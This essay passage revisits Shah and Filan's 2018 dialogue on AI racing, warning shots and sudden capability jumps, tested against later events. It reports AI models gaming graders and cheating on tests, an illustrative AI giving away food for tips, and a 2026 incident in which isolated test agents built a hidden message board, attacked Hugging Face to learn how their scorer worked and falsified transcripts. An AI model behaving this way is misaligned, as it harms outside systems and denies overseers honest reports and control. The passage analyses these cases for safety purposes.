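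Shah was therefore right about when examples would appear, but too optimistic about how much they would settle. His practice has since moved some way towards working on problems early. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, quotes him as favouring research that fixes present problems while forecasting perhaps a year ahead. In a passage quoted on LessWrong in *rohin shah on agi safety*, Shah says his team often looks between three months and five years ahead, whereas in 2018 he gave five years as a reason to wait.

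### Rival developers

Filan also wanted rigour from the start because he expected an AI built without security mindset either to do unacceptable damage or, more probably, not to work and to take a very long time to fix. During that time, a slightly less capable group would overtake its developers, with another group just behind. If the new leader was also careless, it would fail too, and this would repeat until a careful group took the lead or a careless one did unacceptable damage.

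How the cycle ends depends on how often careless projects fail harmlessly. Suppose one group in ten is careful, and each careless attempt has a 20 percent chance of causing unacceptable damage. The chance that a careful group makes its attempt before a careless one causes such damage is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36 percent. If the chance of damage per careless attempt is only 2 percent, the figure rises to about 85 percent. Both calculations assume that no group learns from earlier failures.

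Shah doubted that rivals would be so close. The argument for gradual progress over time is that each improvement builds on the one before, but nothing similar guarantees a smooth range of ability across groups at one moment. He expected large gaps because groups would have unequal resources and limited communication. Without those two conditions, he would have expected competing groups to have similar abilities. Filan found the argument convincing for the moment, but worried that countries such as China and India would develop capable laboratories and that pairs of countries might fail to cooperate.

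In Filan's cycle, the length of a developer's lead matters mainly relative to the time a repair takes. A developer that needs eight months to fix a failure will lose its place to a rival six months behind, but not to one two years behind. Faster progress also widens the gap in ability, even if the rival stays the same number of months behind. If ability on some scale doubles every six months, a rival six months behind has half the leader's score, but if it doubles every month, that rival has one sixty-fourth.

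One well-known case suggests that Shah's two conditions, unequal resources and secrecy, do not guarantee a long lead. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid its full reasoning from users. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to o1 in mathematics and programming even though American export controls restricted China's access to advanced chips.

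Rival companies also run into similar failures. Højmark and colleagues report that early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their work to match. METR, which tests AI models independently, recorded a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The resemblance may come from similar training methods as much as from similar ability. Either way, a company that overtakes a careless rival may well have the same problem.

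Limited communication keeps rivals apart, but it also prevents them from learning from each other's failures. This is a problem for Shah's view, because his hope that failures can be fixed depends on that learning. Companies could share safety research while keeping their other methods secret, and in 2018 Shah saw promising collaboration of this kind. He now points out that sharing information with outsiders can make it more likely to leak.

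He had also cited companies' encouraging commitments to avoid a race. By 2025 he thought such commitments were not binding. He believed Anthropic, for example, had dropped some of the strong language in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. He approved of that change because the best safety measures keep changing, and said he trusted Google, his employer, more because it promises less. But outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company dropped a promise because of new research or because of a competitor. Shah would rather have independent evaluators with good access to the companies, or detailed public scorecards that might make companies compete on safety.

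Shah also told Filan in 2018 that if cooperation broke down as badly as Filan's argument required, technical work would be nearly useless, so he was happy to ignore that possibility when choosing what to work on. This makes sense if cooperation either holds or collapses. Between those extremes, companies under pressure may still adopt safety measures that place little burden on them, and technical research can reduce that burden. Shah now advises outside researchers to show a company exactly what to do and why doing it will not harm the other things the company needs from its model.

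Filan said that even without close competitors, his other arguments implied that research without security mindset would reliably be useless. Shah agreed that a vastly superhuman AI built without security mindset would turn out very badly, but he thought modest improvements on the rigour of leading researchers would be enough for an AI only slightly more powerful than ones people already understood.

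Shah hopes that AI could speed up alignment research along with its own development, but he doesn't have the same hope for governance. Governance needs different skills, and he suspects that people in governance will be less willing to hand work to AI. Agreements between rivals could then fall behind just as the AI systems they cover start to change fastest.

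## The comment discussion: warning shots, sudden jumps and decisions to deploy

Shah's method depends on warning shots, which are failures that do limited harm and alert people to a larger danger. In the comments under the dialogue, Daniel Kokotajlo asked for concrete examples, because many people he respected seemed confident that every plausible kind of alignment failure would appear first in a system too weak to do massive damage. He kept imagining AIs that were either clever enough to hide their treachery until it was too late or too stupid for the problem to arise. He granted that human society has plenty of criminals who fall between these extremes. But he thought AI might pass through the human range of intelligence quickly even in a slow takeoff, and he found it implausible that warning shots would let developers catch every problem, even if they caught some.

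Even if each kind of catastrophic failure is likely to appear early in a harmless form, it may be unlikely that all of them will. Suppose there are ten kinds, and each has a 90 percent chance of appearing this way. If those chances are independent, there is only about a 35 percent chance that all ten will.

### The cash-register AI

Shah replied with a story about an imaginary company, Opensoft, which trains a language model to take orders and payment in restaurants. Soon after the launch, a customer discovers how to get a free meal. When the AI asks how they are, they mention that they have just broken up with a partner of ten years, and it tells them the food is free. Opensoft expects the AI to adapt once it starts losing money. Two days later the trick still works, the losses have reached millions of dollars, and people replace the AI at the tills.

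After a few months, the engineers find the cause. They had trained the AI to get money from customers, but during training it could influence the tip and not the price of a meal, so it learned to value tips 100 times as much as payment. Many customers who trick it feel guilty and leave a much larger tip than usual, so the AI keeps giving food away.

In an example with invented prices, a customer who pays $20 and tips $2 is worth 220 points to this AI, and one who pays nothing and tips $5 is worth 500. Opensoft receives $22 from the first and $5 from the second. Under this scoring, the AI prefers to give away a $20 meal whenever guilt adds more than 20 cents to the tip.

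In the story, safety researchers recognize that the AI's abilities carried over to a new situation but the intended goal did not, and news of the failure spreads through the leading AI companies. This AI falls in the middle range that Kokotajlo had trouble imagining, because it is capable enough to lose millions but does nothing to hide the losses. It is a good example of an inner alignment failure, but we can't infer much from it about deceptive alignment, where the system would have a reason to charge the full price until nobody was checking.

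Kokotajlo asked whether such warning shots had already happened. He mentioned an AI that was supposed to race a boat but went round in circles collecting power-ups, and a version of GPT that produced sexually explicit text because of a reversed sign in its training. Shah said "kind of". He usually reserved the term for cases with significant economic impact, and neither example had cost anyone much. He thought Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas, might count because of the bad publicity. Yet he also said that the boat example had been very influential and had the effects he expected of a warning shot, so economic loss is only a rough guide to whether people will pay attention.

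Kokotajlo now found the idea coherent. Companies and politicians might ignore a theoretical argument, or even a real-world demonstration, but listen once such failures were costing millions of dollars. He still doubted that they would respond well. They might apply a quick fix, or decide that the AI had failed because it was not smart enough and build a smarter one. In a race, losing a few million might not deter anyone who expected larger profits. He also asked whether influence-seeking systems would produce such warnings at all.

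He also thought several months was too long for a diagnosis. If an ability doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/T) during a diagnosis that takes d months. During a four-month diagnosis, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 if the doubling time is seven months, or about 2.2 if the doubling time is 3.6 months. With the shorter doubling time, if the repair takes another four months, the ability grows by a factor of 4.7 in total.

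Shah answered that the cash register in his example was a weak system from a time when the American economy might be growing at 4 percent a year, so a few months would not matter much. He expected warning shots in the faster period too, but found them harder to describe because companies would have changed how they do research and release products. He called slow takeoff a major crux for him. He recalled estimating the chance of doom at about 80 percent if takeoff were fast, although he struggled to imagine what people meant by fast takeoff.

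### Scaling up a new method

Another commenter expected new methods to interrupt gradual progress. BERT, a language model from 2018, was not much better than older recurrent networks on small datasets, but it improved more with scale. A company might find another such method and put 100 or 10,000 times as much computing power into it just to see what happened. Old safety fixes might not carry over to the new method. DeepMind, for instance, had dealt with some alignment problems in Atari games by adding a controller that chose between strategies. Developers who switched learning methods might not bother to rebuild the controller, or might rebuild it and find it no longer worked.

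Shah asked why anyone would attempt a 10,000-fold increase without trying a 100-fold one first. If the original run costs 1 unit, the trial costs 100 and the full run 10,000, so the trial adds 1 percent to the cost. But it allows only one check for problems before another 100-fold increase. Trials at 10, 100 and 1,000 units add about 11 percent, and if each run is only twice as large as the one before, the trials together cost almost as much as the final run.

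Shah did not think such small steps were necessary. He estimated that a 10,000-fold increase in computing power goes with 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. He did not consider the change from GPT-2 to GPT-3 an important discontinuity, and jumps of that size did not make him pessimistic about fixing problems through engineering. He also wanted people to state their predictions in dollars, because companies already spent so much on computing that a sudden jump from computing alone seemed nearly impossible.

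The commenter agreed that new ideas rarely cause an immediate jump, because researchers try them at small scale first, but asked what a company would do if an alarm went off halfway through scaling up. Shah said that ideally the company would already have applied the known safety measures. Otherwise it would switch the system off, because its staff would remember how another imaginary company, "Amabook", had lost a billion dollars to an AI that embezzled from it. His answer to sudden jumps depends on developers having learned from an earlier warning shot when to stop.

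### How smooth and how fast progress has been

The record since then mostly supports Shah on sudden jumps. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that developers had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's without any very large jump in ability. Shah told Wiblin that he and the research group Epoch AI had combined benchmark scores from 2020 onwards into one measure and also found steady progress.

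That steady progress has become much faster. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the AI completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate that the horizon doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

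AI may be improving more slowly at ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's actual figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a speed-up on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The estimate of 2.2 times growth during a four-month diagnosis is therefore reasonable for software tasks but may be too high for others.

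A jump in hacking ability has caused the most concern. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found the model about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of some fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. That is tiny by the standard of AI Impacts, which looked for jumps equal to ten years of earlier progress. But if hacking ability grew as fast as METR's time horizons, seven months would bring nearly a fourfold gain. The UK AI Security Institute also described Mythos Preview as a step up in a field already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks, whereas this one could carry out multi-stage attacks that would take professionals days.

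Practical impact can also jump sharply while scores rise steadily, as Wiblin pointed out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* He added that the benchmarks did not measure what had worried people most, the ability to find serious unknown flaws in important software. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports the institute's finding that giving an existing model more computing power at the time of use can be enough to produce a notable jump in ability. A developer who tests a model with little computing power may therefore underestimate what it can do with more.

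Shah expected progress to speed up in calendar time once AI did more of the research, and this seems to have begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence, most of which Anthropic then redacted. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

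Kokotajlo and his co-authors changed their forecasts in response. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Tom Davidson accepts the shorter timeline but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) notes that extra AI labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress without causing a shortage of computing power for experiments, though one could still appear. In December 2025 Shah expected the first automated researchers to be expensive and inefficient, which would put years between them and a full intelligence explosion. His argument in the comments depends on a gap of about that length, because he defended taking months to diagnose a failure only for a world that had not yet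 sped up.

### Deploying because nothing has gone wrong

Kokotajlo also worried about what companies would conclude if there were no warning shots. In his scenario, a company builds a model the size of a human brain that makes GPT-3 look as limited as GPT-1. The model is obviously valuable but still makes silly mistakes. MIRI warns that it may already be deceptively aligned and able to take over the world. The company releases it anyway, arguing that because sudden jumps are unlikely and nobody has seen a warning shot, any alignment problem will be harmless.

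Shah thought this sounded quite likely and said he would probably make similar arguments, though based on past trends rather than a belief in slow takeoff. He assumed the new model would be about ten times larger than the last, and argued that earlier tenfold increases had changed general ability too little for one more to make a takeover plausible. Going straight from GPT-3 to a brain-sized model would have required about 500,000 times the computing power, which he estimated would cost high hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

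Kokotajlo asked whether Shah would generally conclude that MIRI was wrong about a problem whenever no warning shot for it had occurred. Shah answered, "Yes, as a prior," and added that he would also look at MIRI's arguments. He applied the reasoning from trends only to catastrophe and did not expect to use it against deception.

The restriction matters because the absence of failures is good evidence only against problems that would probably have shown up. Suppose a company starts with a 20 percent chance that its model has a dangerous flaw. If earlier models with the flaw would have revealed it 90 percent of the time, and none did, the chance falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2 percent. If the flaw makes models conceal it, so that earlier ones would have revealed it only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 0.18 ÷ 0.98, or about 18 percent. Opensoft could learn a lot from a year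 of balanced tills about flaws that would have caused discrepancies, but little about whether a model was waiting for a better opportunity.

Even a 2 percent risk may be too high if the harm is irreversible. Shah said that in Kokotajlo's scenario he would mainly be thinking about how much caution such an extreme loss demands. People cannot determine that from the absence of warning shots.

Another comment supported Shah for a different reason. When GPT-3 failed to balance brackets, Yudkowsky thought there was a real possibility that it was being deceptive, and he offered a $1,000 bounty on the question. Someone else's analysis persuaded the commenter that deception was unlikely. The commenter concluded that people with MIRI's views suspect deception too readily, and that the company in the scenario might well be right to release its model. This is a fair reason to give less weight to suspicion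 alone, but it is a single false alarm about a weak system. Someone who expects deception only from much stronger AI would also have expected GPT-3 not to be deceptive.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a test of OpenAI's models produced the kind of failure that Kokotajlo had asked Shah to describe. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them set up an unapproved message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

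Faults in the benchmark made some tasks impossible, and many of the agents on the board were looking for a way to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had apparently never added that check, so the agents could have cheated without the attack.

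These agents were capable enough to cause trouble but could not keep it secret for long, which supports Shah's view that a middle range exists. They falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined, in small and fairly obvious ways. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks they could easily have been more secretive if they had been trying to fool people instead of the scorer. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last clear one. Six months earlier, the typical case was a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, so on her estimates the middle range lasts about a year.

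OpenAI was slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In the chronology in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, OpenAI spotted suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it on 21 July. The diagnosis was quicker than in Shah's story, as OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 38 days after it noticed the problem. At METR's doubling rate, time horizons grow by about 27 percent in 38 days.

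OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It is less clear whether the direct damage meets Shah's standard of significant economic impact. The agents compromised production systems at Hugging Face and, as Axios reports, reached other companies' environments, but this was not a direct financial loss in the millions. The consequences for OpenAI come closer to the standard. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused some of its work, temporarily slowed its testing and isolated its agents more strictly. It also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles dangerous abilities, although The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for that framework in July.

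Most of these measures strengthen the agents' containment but do not remove their inclination to cheat, so they are only part of the repair that Shah had in mind. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later admitted that their own systems had also gone rogue.

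In Kokotajlo's summary of Shah's view, a costly failure should make both politicians and companies listen. *What happened*, an analysis of the incident, urges policymakers to treat it as a clear warning shot and as part of a trend. Kokotajlo's scenario placed the danger at release, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the model that did most to drive the attack was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would therefore not have covered this case.
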